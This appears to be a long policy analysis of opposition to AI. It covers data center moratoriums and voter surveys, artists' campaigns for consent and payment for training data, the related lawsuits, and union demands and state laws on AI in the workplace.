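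In a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 57% chose to ban a local data center when the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative included required safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to let the data center be built. The institute takes this to mean that voters oppose "data centers without rules."

The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and protections for workers, but not electricity bills, water use or noise. At least 19% of voters stopped supporting a ban on a local data center after hearing about rules for AI, which would make little sense if they cared only about the building. However, the questions prompted people to think about AI, unlike a ballot measure on a rezoning. It is less clear why 38% still wanted a ban. Some may reject AI under any rules, while others may have noticed that the safeguards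 would not protect their wells or lower their power bills.

Many people also distrust those who make the decisions. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited data centers. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for the Harwood measure, said residents had been "blindsided" by how fast the Applied Digital project moved. Microsoft and other companies have promised not to pass on higher electricity costs, but many voters don't believe them. Because a person can distrust these companies without opposing AI, such votes are best counted as demands for a say in the decisions.

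A vote against a data center is a poor measure of hostility to AI, because opponents include people who want AI stopped, people who want rules for it, and people who would oppose any large industrial building on that land. The local results show that these groups can win together, but not how large each group is.

### The claims about electricity and water

The complaint about electricity is better founded than the one about water. A 300-megawatt data center planned for Lysander, New York, would use about as much electricity as 250,000 average American homes if it ran at full capacity all year. Data centers could use more than 9% of the nation's electricity by 2030, according to a federal laboratory projection cited in *Data Centers* (McWard, 2026).

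A data center can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on its contract and how much spare capacity the area has. A utility may have to build power lines and plants to serve it, and regulators sometimes let the utility recover part of the cost from all customers. The added demand can also push up the price of power when supply is tight. But the data center also helps pay for the existing grid, and if it pays more than the costs it adds, other customers' bills can fall.

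Residents have reason to worry, but a rise in bills after a data center opens does not prove that the data center caused it. About 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years told Consumer Reports that their electric bill had gone up, and fuel prices and repairs to old equipment also raise bills. Regulators can deal with much of the problem by making developers pay for the upgrades their data centers need. Hochul's package in New York includes such a requirement.

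Press accounts cite water more often than any other reason for local opposition, according to Heatmap. Understanding AI answers that data centers use little water compared with factories, farming or leisure, and calls the issue greatly exaggerated. That is true nationally, but a town draws on particular wells and pipes. Grove City's new rule applies to developments that use more than 500,000 gallons a day. That is about as much as 1,700 households use at home, or roughly half of what all the homes in a township the size of Howell use. Many data centers use far less because they recirculate their cooling water, so it helps a planning board to know how the building will be cooled and where the water will come from.

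Complaints about land and noise need less checking, because they depend mostly on the plans for the site. For example, a proposed 635-megawatt data center near Massena, New York, would have 316 diesel generators, which neighbors could object to without exaggerating.

### What a moratorium would do to AI

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to slow AI itself. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), they describe the bill as a pause in AI development that would "give democracy a chance to catch up." A national halt would probably slow AI, since companies need more computers to train larger models and serve more users. The ban on upgrades matters most for this purpose, because without it companies could replace old chips with faster ones in existing buildings.

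A complete freeze on new data centers would not stop AI progress, because existing ones would keep running and developers would keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year. At that rate, after two years the same machines could do what once took nine times as many. Companies would also have to divide a fixed supply of computing power between research and paying customers. They might raise prices for users and protect research, which is the opposite of what people worried about superintelligence want.

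Local moratoriums have a much weaker effect because developers can try elsewhere, as the developer in Matthews, North Carolina, did. Moving still takes time and money, and if most towns with enough land and power refused data centers, companies would begin to run short of sites. Clarksville's vote suggests companies haven't reached that point. A state moratorium covers a larger area, but developers can still try the other 49 states.

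A national moratorium could push construction to other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data center in May 2025. To prevent this, the federal bill would ban exports of AI computer hardware to any country without comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would cut off close allies as well as rivals. It would make relocation much harder for American companies, but it could not stop China from building data centers with Chinese chips, and it would give other countries a strong reason to make their own chips.

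The better argument for a moratorium is that it gives lawmakers leverage. Companies can now keep building while Congress does nothing, so they lose little from delay. If construction were halted until Congress passed a law, each month of delay would cost them money, giving them a reason to accept rules they now oppose. Understanding AI notes that advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor rights could all use that pressure.

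A Congress that could pass the moratorium could probably pass the rules too, though legislators may find it easier to agree on a halt than on the details of product approval or job protection. The halt could also lead to weak rules, because companies would lobby for the weakest law that ended it, and the many neighbors who joined the campaign because of one building might be satisfied once that building was gone.

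Local governments already have some of this leverage, and they use it for local purposes. Perry, Ohio, voted to make data center developers post a financial guarantee before they receive certain tax breaks. Under New York's order, the first statewide moratorium, officials are to study electricity, water, air and climate. Governor Hochul could lift the moratorium after settling those four issues, without adding any rules about what AI may do.

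## Consent and payment for training data: what artists want

Artists have complained to governments and courts about the use of their work in training sets. In most of their campaigns, they ask that companies get permission before training on a work and pay for it. Keeping a data center out of a town doesn't help an illustrator whose pictures are already in a training set.

### What the terms mean for one illustrator

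Suppose an illustrator has posted 400 pictures online over ten years, and a company copies them, along with a few billion others, to train an image generator.

Consent means an artist agreed before a company used her pictures to train a model, compensation means the company paid her, and credit means it named her. Artists often ask for all three, but each can exist without the others. For example, people who release pictures under an open license consent without pay, and a court can award damages for a use the artist would have refused. Credit is the hardest to provide, because each picture changes the model only slightly and nobody can reliably list the artists behind a given output. A company could at least name artists in a published list of its training material, so they would know which company to ask for payment.

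A license is an artist's permission to use her work on agreed terms, such as a fee, a time limit or a ban on imitating her. An opt-in rule requires a license before any training on her work, while an opt-out rule requires one only if she objects.

A text and data mining exception is a clause in copyright law that lets people copy works without permission so that computers can look for patterns in them. The UK has had one since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. The European Union also has a general exception, but copyright holders can opt out. India is considering a statutory licence, which would let companies train on any work they can lawfully access if they pay a rate set by the government.

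| Rule | May the company train on her pictures? | What she must do | Does she get money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in licensing | Only if she agrees | Negotiate, or join a body that negotiates for her | Yes, if the two agree on a fee |
| Exception with opt-out | Yes, unless she objects | Mark her pictures in a form that software can read | Only if she objects and then sells a license |
| Broad exception | Yes, if it has lawful access | Nothing, though she could put her work behind a paywall | No |
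| Statutory license | Yes | Register for payment | Yes, at the official rate |

An opt-out gives an artist limited protection. She can tell web crawlers to stay off her own site, but she can't control a client's site or a fan's page that shows the same drawing. If she objects after a company has trained its model, her pictures have already shaped it. Developers dislike late objections too. OpenAI told the UK government that they would force it to recheck its data before every training run.

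### What 11,520 people told the UK government

In December 2024 the UK government asked for views on four options: leave copyright law unchanged, require licenses in all cases, create a broad exception, or create an exception with an opt-out and transparency rules. It preferred the last. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports that 88% of the 10,112 responses submitted through the online survey were for licensing in all cases, 7% for no change, 3% for the exception with an opt-out, and 0.5% for the broad exception.

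The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also counted preferences stated in some 1,400 emails, bringing the total to 11,520 responses. Including these emails lowered the share for licensing to 81% and raised the share for no change to 10%, while the opt-out stayed at 3%. Licensing and no change overlap because UK law already requires permission for most copying. Many people who chose licensing wanted the government to make that law easier to enforce, mainly by forcing companies to disclose what they train on. About nine in ten respondents therefore wanted no new copyright exception.

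Respondents included AI developers, academics, libraries and lawyers, but most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries. More than 3,000 followed templates from organizations, so we know that organized groups appealed for responses, which was only likely in the White House's AI consultation. Licensing would have had majority support even without the templates. If a third of all responses were templates and every one of them backed licensing, just over 70% of the rest would still have backed it.

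The larger problem is that some people had more reason to respond than others. Illustrators stood to lose from an opt-out, while people who use a chatbot to draft emails had little reason to answer a consultation on copyright law. Most respondents from the technology sector wanted one of the two exceptions. The consultation is good evidence that creative workers who follow the issue are nearly united against an opt-out, but it provides little evidence of what the British public thinks.

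The survey also had no option to forbid training. Someone who wants generative AI gone would probably have ticked "licensing in all cases" because it was the strictest option, so the 88% includes both people who would sell a license and people who never would.

The opt-out did badly partly because developers and artists expected it to fail in different ways. If most artists objected, developers would be short of material and would train elsewhere. If few managed to object, the rule would work like a broad copyright exception, and artists trying to sell licenses would compete with free copies. The government admitted it could not predict which would happen.

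### What the government did next

While the consultation was open, members of the UK Parliament tried to add disclosure duties to a bill on data. The duties did not become law, but the final act required the government to report on copyright and AI by March 18, 2026. In that report, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred policy and did not choose a replacement. The government promised to work on transparency and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident the change would work. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option.

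It did discuss a narrower exception that would cover uses such as scientific research but not models that generate work competing with the originals. Under such a rule, a laboratory could train a model to find patterns in medical papers, but nobody could use the exception to train an image generator on the illustrator's drawings. This would address much of the complaint about competition, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to be asked every time.

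Little has happened since. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data and gathered 10,463 signatures, about a tenth of what Parliament requires before it considers a debate. In August the government replied that it would look at best practice. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* noted that the announcement of the new minister did not mention intellectual property. By October 13, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons committee on digital policy and culture, was asking which minister was in charge of AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

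British artists blocked a change they feared but did not get the disclosure rules they wanted. They still achieved more than the individuals who wrote to the White House, though the British had the easier task of defending existing law against a specific proposal.

Australia may repeat the British argument. It ruled out a data mining exception in October 2025, but a plan for an opt-out leaked a year later, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). The article adds that Paul McCartney and Elton John fought the British version. Opposition in Australia was growing by November, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners.

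### The American inquiry

The US Copyright Office opened a similar inquiry in August 2023 and received 10,371 comments. Two economists at the consulting firm Cornerstone Research used a language model to classify them, with human review. (The British government, by contrast, promised that people would read every response, and assigned about 80 officials to do it.)

Gupta and Ilin found in *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments* that 91.1% of 9,788 "general public" comments were negative about AI. Among 583 "expert" comments, 51.8% were negative, 35% neutral and 13.2% positive. They conclude that the experts were "far more balanced".

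The "expert" group includes every comment with a readable attachment, whatever the commenter's expertise. A trade association that uploaded a PDF counts as an expert, while an illustrator who typed a comment into the form counts as the general public. The split between organized interests explains much of the balance of sentiment in the expert group, where 75% of content creators were negative, compared with 21.4% of technology companies. Lawyers and researchers also write in a neutral tone even when they want strict rules, and the model classified tone.

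The finding on policy is even weaker. Of 242 expert comments about fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, 39% argued that it should not cover training. Gupta and Ilin interpret this as widespread support for applying fair use, but the other 61% of comments include any that took no side, and the analysis doesn't report how many argued in favor.

In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office thought some training would qualify as fair use, but that copying huge numbers of works to make commercial products that compete with them went beyond fair use, especially when companies got the copies illegally. It recommended letting the licensing market develop before Congress stepped in.

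### The campaigns

Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer, ran the audio team at Stability AI. He resigned in November 2023 because the company argued that training on copyrighted work was fair use. In October 2024 he published a one-sentence statement calling unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat" to the livelihoods of creative people. Tens of thousands of people have signed it, including the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, the actor Julianne Moore and Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA.

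He also organized *Is This What We Want?*, an album that more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released on the last day of the UK consultation. It consists of recordings of empty studios and concert halls. The titles of its twelve tracks spell out "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies."

In the United States, record companies, unions and artists' groups formed the Human Artistry Campaign in March 2023. In its principles, the campaign accepts that AI can help people make art but insists that companies license the works, voices and likenesses they use. In January 2026 it launched a second appeal, Stealing Isn't Innovation, supported by several hundred actors, writers and musicians.

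None of these campaigns asks for a ban on generative AI. Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained, an organization that certifies AI models whose makers had permission to use their training data. People who would never license their work can also sign the statement, since they too oppose unlicensed training, so the number of signatures doesn't indicate how many signers would be satisfied with payment.

### Artists who would license and artists who would refuse

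Among the people who defended existing copyright law, the UK government found many who were hostile to AI development in general, and others who saw benefits for the creative industries and objected only to how developers behave. Phelan's petition belongs with the second group, since it states that it "isn't about rejecting technology." The government published no count of either group, and surveys of whether artists use AI don't show how large each one is, because an illustrator might refuse to use an image generator and still accept a fee for letting developers train on her old drawings.

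Some illustrators would be satisfied with a fair price and the right to say no. An illustrator who refuses to license her work because she would lose commissions to image generators might agree if the fee were high enough. But a contract would not address the objection of an illustrator who thinks machine-made pictures degrade art.

Opt-in licensing only partly protects an illustrator. She can keep her own pictures out of the training data, but if enough others sell theirs, a company will build an image generator anyway, and her clients may use it. Copyright covers her particular pictures but not her style, so the company could legally hire someone to draw like her and train on the results.

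Artists who want to be paid and artists who want AI companies shut down can support the same law as long as companies train without asking, but they are likely to split once companies offer licenses. Universal and Warner, two of the largest record companies, sued the AI music company Udio and then licensed their music to it. That could be a victory for musicians who wanted to be paid, depending on their contracts, but musicians who wanted Udio shut down lost two powerful allies.

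### Faces and voices

Artists separately demand consent for the use of their likeness, because copyright protects a recording or photograph but not the voice or face in it. The person recorded or photographed often doesn't own that copyright either, since it usually belongs to the producer or photographer. In April 2023, a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd drew over nine million views and streams before platforms removed it. A documentary has also used an AI copy of Stephen Fry's voice without his permission.

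British law partly protects famous people, who can sue someone who passes off a product as theirs. Claimants have to show that the fake exploits their reputation, which an unknown voice actor usually can't do. The performers' union Equity is petitioning for a new personality right, in Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*. The UK government said in March that it would explore one and planned a consultation for summer 2026. In October Dinenage was still asking when the consultation would start.

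In the United States, many states let people control the commercial use of their name and image, and Tennessee extended its law to AI imitations of voices in 2024. Hollywood actors have won similar control by contract. In July 2024, the Copyright Office recommended a national law that would protect people for at least their lifetime. The deepfakes bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would partly carry out that recommendation.

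Musicians are already using likeness law where copyright is uncertain. The singer Jason Isbell is leading a class action against Suno, a company that generates songs, and 16 more plaintiffs, including The Chicks, joined in November, according to *Creative & media* from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. The suit relies on the right of publicity and Illinois's biometric data law, and makes no copyright claims.

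Likeness rights have support well beyond the arts because anyone can be faked. These rights protect a person's face and voice, so they would not help illustrators whose work AI companies copied.

### Where the lawsuits stand

As of November 5, American courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Judges decide fair use case by case, considering the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the company copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

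The largest payout came from a case about piracy. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 per eligible work and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026). The first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of November 23, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

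The Anthropic settlement pays authors a significant sum, though many share it with a publisher. It compensates them for past copying but doesn't require Anthropic to get their consent before training on books it has bought. An illustrator gets nothing unless she holds rights in one of the listed books.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, largely because the authors who sued had brought little evidence of harm. But he wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since AI could flood the market with competing works. A federal appeals court has ruled against a legal research startup that used material from the Westlaw database, but stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

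The next major decision may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times. The parties have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI argues that its models learn from works without reproducing them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that produces competing products. Copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits in November, by Harfield's count.

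European courts have focused on whether a trained model contains copies. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image model trained abroad was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty took that ruling to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A Munich court ruled the opposite way on an OpenAI model that could reproduce song lyrics. An image generator that has learned from the illustrator but can't reproduce any of her drawings looks more like the London case, which weakens her claim in Europe.

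### Would licensing work?

Licensing would probably pay most individual artists very little. News publishers signed 68% of the licensing deals that companies announced between March 2023 and February 2025, and image suppliers signed 14%. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth an estimated £40 million a year. Developers want large catalogs with a single owner, so an illustrator with 400 pictures has almost no bargaining power. If a company divided $100 million equally among two billion pictures, that illustrator would receive five cents a picture, or $20 in all.

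Books earn more per title because there are fewer of them. HarperCollins reportedly asked authors for permission to license their books for AI training, at $5,000 a title with half going to the author. That $2,500 won't replace the income from a writing career, but it is a useful sum for an old book that no longer sells.

Artists can improve their position by bargaining together. UK collecting societies represent over 600,000 rights holders and pay out more than £2.5 billion a year for uses other than AI training. That averages about £4,000 each, though payments vary widely and some rights holders are companies. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency planned an opt-in collective license for AI training in 2026, but only for text. It would also help if AI developers spent more on licensing, which makes up just 0.1% of their budgets according to a report cited by the Publishers Association.

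A licensing rule could also favor rich companies. A startup can't negotiate with thousands of rights holders, and Britain's Startup Coalition warned that such a rule would widen the gap between small firms and technology giants. The rule would barely affect some giants, because they can train on what users post to their own platforms under terms of service that few people read. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI under such terms. But the present legal uncertainty favors rich companies too. Anthropic could afford a $1.5 billion settlement that would have bankrupted almost any startup. A collective license at a published price, with lower rates for small firms, would be fairer to newcomers than either individual negotiation or the present uncertainty.

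Whether licensing would slow AI depends more on the need for permission than on the fee. Anthropic kept releasing more capable models in the months after its settlement won approval. Getting permission would be harder, because a company would have to track down the owners of billions of pictures, and under a strict opt-in rule it would have to leave out every work whose owner didn't answer. This would affect general-purpose models most, while a company could train a model for a narrow task on a smaller licensed collection.

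One country acting alone would have little effect on the pace of AI development, since large developers told the UK government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. The UK could bar models that did not meet its copyright rules, but the government fears that companies would then delay or withdraw new products. A ruling against OpenAI in New York would have a much larger effect.

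India's proposed statutory license would avoid most of the delay, because companies would pay without having to ask permission. An illustrator could register for a share of the proceeds but could not refuse to let companies train on her drawings.

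## What unions want: a say over AI at work

Illustrators usually deal with AI companies on their own, so they have to sue or lobby to be asked for consent or paid. Unionized workers can bargain with their employer. Unions mainly want a say in how employers introduce AI, and they ask for advance notice, negotiation, limits on surveillance, human review of decisions about workers, and a share of the gains.

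Suppose a warehouse wants to install cameras and software that score how fast each packer works. A ban would forbid such systems in every warehouse. Under the union demand, managers would have to tell the packers before buying the system and then negotiate with them over it. The packers might accept the cameras if nobody could lose a job over a score alone and part of the savings went into wages. They might also refuse, but American employers can generally impose their final offer once talks reach a genuine deadlock, so a right to bargain would not give the packers a veto.

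### What the AFL-CIO and the TUC ask for

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 American unions that represent nearly 15 million workers, set out eight principles in *Principles to Protect Workers* (2025). The first is that unions and management should negotiate the adoption of new technology. The AFL-CIO also wants workers to get advance notice, income support and retraining if they still lose their jobs.

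The federation also wants employers to tell workers what data they collect and to get their opt-in consent. It describes monitoring systems that can alert managers when employees talk in a bathroom or say the word "union". Under its proposals, a person would have to review automated decisions, and workers could appeal those about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. Workers could also override an AI system on professional grounds without retaliation, which matters most in jobs where a mistake could kill someone.

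Several of the AFL-CIO's demands go beyond the workplace. It wants unions to be involved in publicly funded AI research, developers and employers to face penalties when their systems do harm, and creators to be asked for consent and paid when their work is used for training. It also wants government agencies to negotiate with their own staff before adopting tools that affect jobs or services.

Unions' demand for a share of the gains from AI is their least developed. The AFL-CIO wants "an economy that benefits everyone" but names no mechanism, such as a shorter work week at the same pay. Taxes on AI or public ownership of it would share the gains through government instead. Sharing the gains is popular, at least in the abstract. *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, in the union newsletter The School Leader, reports polling in which 78% of voters thought workers should share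 in the profits AI creates and 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers use it.

In the United Kingdom, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation whose unions have more than five million members, published a draft Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill in April 2024. The bill would require employers to consult unions on high-risk uses of AI, and would give workers a right to human review of AI decisions and a right to switch off outside working hours. The TUC and the AFL-CIO ask for much the same things, but the AFL-CIO wants negotiation, which is stronger than consultation because an employer that only has to consult can go ahead despite a union's objections.

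### State laws

Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so contracts can't protect most workers. In 2025 an AFL-CIO task force began preparing model bills for the states, based partly on proposals in California and Massachusetts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

California has gone furthest. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of bills that California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called the strongest AI guardrails in the country. The best known, SB 947, restricts the use of AI to fire or discipline workers. The bill passed the state senate 28 to 10 and the assembly 53 to 14, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

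Under SB 947, an employer may not fire or discipline someone on an AI system's output alone, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). If the system was the primary evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision. Workers have a right to know that AI played a part, and can ask to see the data behind it. If the warehouse fired a packer over a low score, a manager would need other evidence that the packer was slow. But an employer could argue that the score was only one of several factors. The law also leaves out decisions about pay and scheduling, which the AFL-CIO wants people to review too.

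Two of the other laws limit surveillance. One bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and the other bans AI systems that infer workers' emotional states or collect their neural data. The warehouse could still film and time its packers.

Legislators weakened the bill on layoffs, SB 951, before it passed. The version described by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) required 90 days' notice before AI displaced a specified number of workers, and barred employers from dismissing them during that time. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill, according to the California State Assembly. The union federation says the final law gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and has a state agency study the effect on hiring.

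A notice rule also has to define when AI caused a layoff. Assembly staff proposed requiring notice for job cuts caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or automation. A company that cuts 200 jobs while its sales are falling and software is improving could plausibly blame either one.

The same week, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). The bill would have required much less than the AFL-CIO's principle that agencies should negotiate first. The veto matters despite the bill's narrow scope, because a union that learns about a system after the purchase has little left to bargain over.

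New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce. In August, unions urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Federal preemption would hurt unions badly because they have won most of their AI laws in the states. In Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO and other groups asked Congress to make federal rules "a floor, not a ceiling."

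### What Hollywood's contracts allow

Hollywood writers first asked for something close to a ban on AI. When they went on strike in 2023, their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts or supply source material. The studios offered annual meetings about the technology instead, according to National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023).

The settlement let studios use AI but removed much of the saving from doing so. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* guide (2026) explains the terms. AI is not a writer under the contract, so its output does not count as literary material. If a studio generates a screenplay and hires a writer to fix it, she is the first writer for pay and credit, so the studio can't pay her the lower fee for a rewrite. The studio must also tell her which material came from AI. She may use AI if the studio consents, but the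 studio can't make her use it.

In LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, one writer called the permission to use AI "us being open to the future", but said every writer he knew loathed AI. People who loathe a technology can still settle for control over it, and we could not predict that from a survey of their feelings about AI.

The writers' 2026 contract keeps these terms and adds little on AI. Studios must notify the union if they license scripts to an outside company to train a commercial AI system, and the union can ask to discuss payment, but it can't stop the deal. The memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026) also requires studios to meet with the union at least twice a year, if the union asks, to discuss their use of AI.

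Terms for actors changed more. Their 2023 contract required consent and pay for digital replicas, which are AI copies of a particular performer, but it had gaps. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) compares the old and new terms.

| What the studio does | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed, for productions that start filming from July 1, 2027 |
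| Uses a replica that someone else made | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Consent needed, at least the daily minimum rate, and residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Alters a performance to match the script | No new consent needed | No new consent needed, but only if the actor had that script by the last day of performing the scene |
| Casts a synthetic performer in a human role | Notice to the union and bargaining | Notice and bargaining on a fixed schedule, proof of "significant additional value", and possible damages |

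Studios can now make a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, and the new contract makes clear that the same protections apply to these replicas. Studios also can't use a replica during a strike if the actor could have refused to do the work. Without that rule, a studio could keep filming with replicas while its cast was on strike, and the actors would lose most of their bargaining power.

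A synthetic performer is an AI-generated figure that looks human but copies no identifiable person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress" that alarmed Hollywood in 2025. Before the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, began its talks with the studios, people expected it to propose that studios using a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. Studio sources called this "Tilly Tax" a nonstarter in TheWrap's article *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

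Advertisers have accepted something similar. Under SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract, a producer who uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human principal performer owes one and a half session fees plus pension and health contributions, according to DLA Piper (2025). SAG-AFTRA reported that using an actor's replica also costs one and a half session fees, so advertisers don't avoid the basic fee in either case.

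In film and television, studios must show that a synthetic performer adds "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one. The contract doesn't define the term, but the test is demanding because SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, sees very little difference between what replicas and synthetic performers can do. If a stunt is too dangerous for a person, for example, a studio could use a replica and pay the actor.

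A studio might still argue that a lower budget is a form of value. If arbitrators accept that, the clause will protect few minor roles, and if they don't, it will come close to a ban. Crabtree-Ireland expects each dispute to take about a month, and he thinks that delay and the uncertainty will deter studios. This is plausible for now, but the contract runs until June 2030, and the first arbitration ruling could remove much of the uncertainty.

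Ninety percent of voting writers approved their contract, according to WGA (2026), and over 91% of actors approved theirs, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Members were also voting on pay, and the writers' health fund was in serious trouble, so these votes don't measure satisfaction with the AI terms.

### Where unions want a person in the job

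In some occupations, unions seek bans, or staffing rules with much the same effect. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, back a Massachusetts bill that would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. PYMNTS notes that this would effectively block fully driverless operation. The vehicles would remain legal, but a taxi company would have little reason to buy one if it still had to pay someone to sit in it. Union activists have already helped slow the adoption of autonomous vehicles in Boston, according to Understanding AI.

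Nurses want to keep their title and their authority. An Oregon law, championed by the state's nurses' association, bars AI from using the title "nurse." California's AB 1979 requires licensed professionals, not AI, to make clinical decisions. But Newsom vetoed a bill to protect nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI. California nurses legally have the final say, but they may hesitate to use it if they expect their hospitals to punish them for overruling the software.

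Teachers have won the most explicit bans on replacement. California now bars its state university system from replacing faculty with AI, and requires public school employees and contractors to be human. These rules prevent a district from putting a chatbot in charge of a class, but they may still let it buy tutoring software, leave a retired teacher's job unfilled and give the remaining teachers larger classes. A limit on class sizes would protect jobs more reliably.

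The writers' contract already requires certain series to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. The 2026 version extends the rule to more pay-television and streaming shows, according to the WGA's summary. A studio that must employ two writers anyway saves little by having software do their revisions.

California also pays some employers to keep people. Under a law Newsom signed to support local news, an eligible newsroom gets a tax credit of $20,000 for each of its first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that. A newsroom with eight reporters would get $145,000, and would lose $45,000 if it replaced three of them with AI. The taxpayer-funded credit makes replacing reporters less profitable without banning it.

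### Whether labor has one demand

Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labor, told Understanding AI that if you asked the head of the AFL-CIO what she wanted from AI policy, "I don't think there would be a clear answer." He thinks labor still needs a movement with clear goals and conditions for winning.

The AFL-CIO did have an answer, since it had published its eight principles months earlier. But the document supports Merchant's larger point, because it contains dozens of requests, from apprenticeships to deepfake penalties, and doesn't rank them. It is also much harder to tell when AI has become "worker-centered" than whether Congress has halted data center construction.

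The vagueness is partly deliberate. If the main demand is that workers negotiate over AI, the terms should differ between a hospital and a film set. Unions also disagree about how much AI to accept. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reports that some union leaders who embrace AI face resistance from their members. These leaders and members can both support a demand for negotiation until they have to decide what to ask for.

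California's laws have since given unions some clear, winnable goals that other states can copy, such as human review before a firing. Merchant himself wrote in October that the laws begin to form a framework for workers' rights. Unions still lack a single demand that would make a good slogan.

### What the evidence on jobs means for the case

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether AI is reducing employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, of Stanford University, found no widespread displacement in the United States, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada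 also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

If AI is doing harm, it seems to mainly affect people who never get hired. Layoff notices and severance terms can't help a 23-year-old without a job, so these results strengthen the case for tracking hiring. An earlier version of California's SB 951 would have provided the missing information by requiring employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI.

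The case for staffing rules would be stronger if these studies showed mass layoffs, but they don't. However, they cover the recent past, and AI agents have become much better at paid freelance work in the past year. Unions can reasonably want protections in place before any layoffs, since workers have less bargaining power once their employer no longer needs them. The case for limiting surveillance and reviewing automated firings doesn't depend on job losses.

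### Whether the rules protect insiders

Critics argue that such rules protect people who already have jobs at the expense of customers and newcomers. If every driverless taxi needs an attendant, passengers pay the attendant's wages, and people who can't drive may get fewer rides. If driverless cars prove safer than human drivers, delaying them also means more people die in crashes. Employers who find it hard to replace staff may hire fewer people, which would hurt the young workers who already seem most exposed.

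Some people who sympathize with unions object to their AI demands. Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) supported the writers on pay but not on AI.

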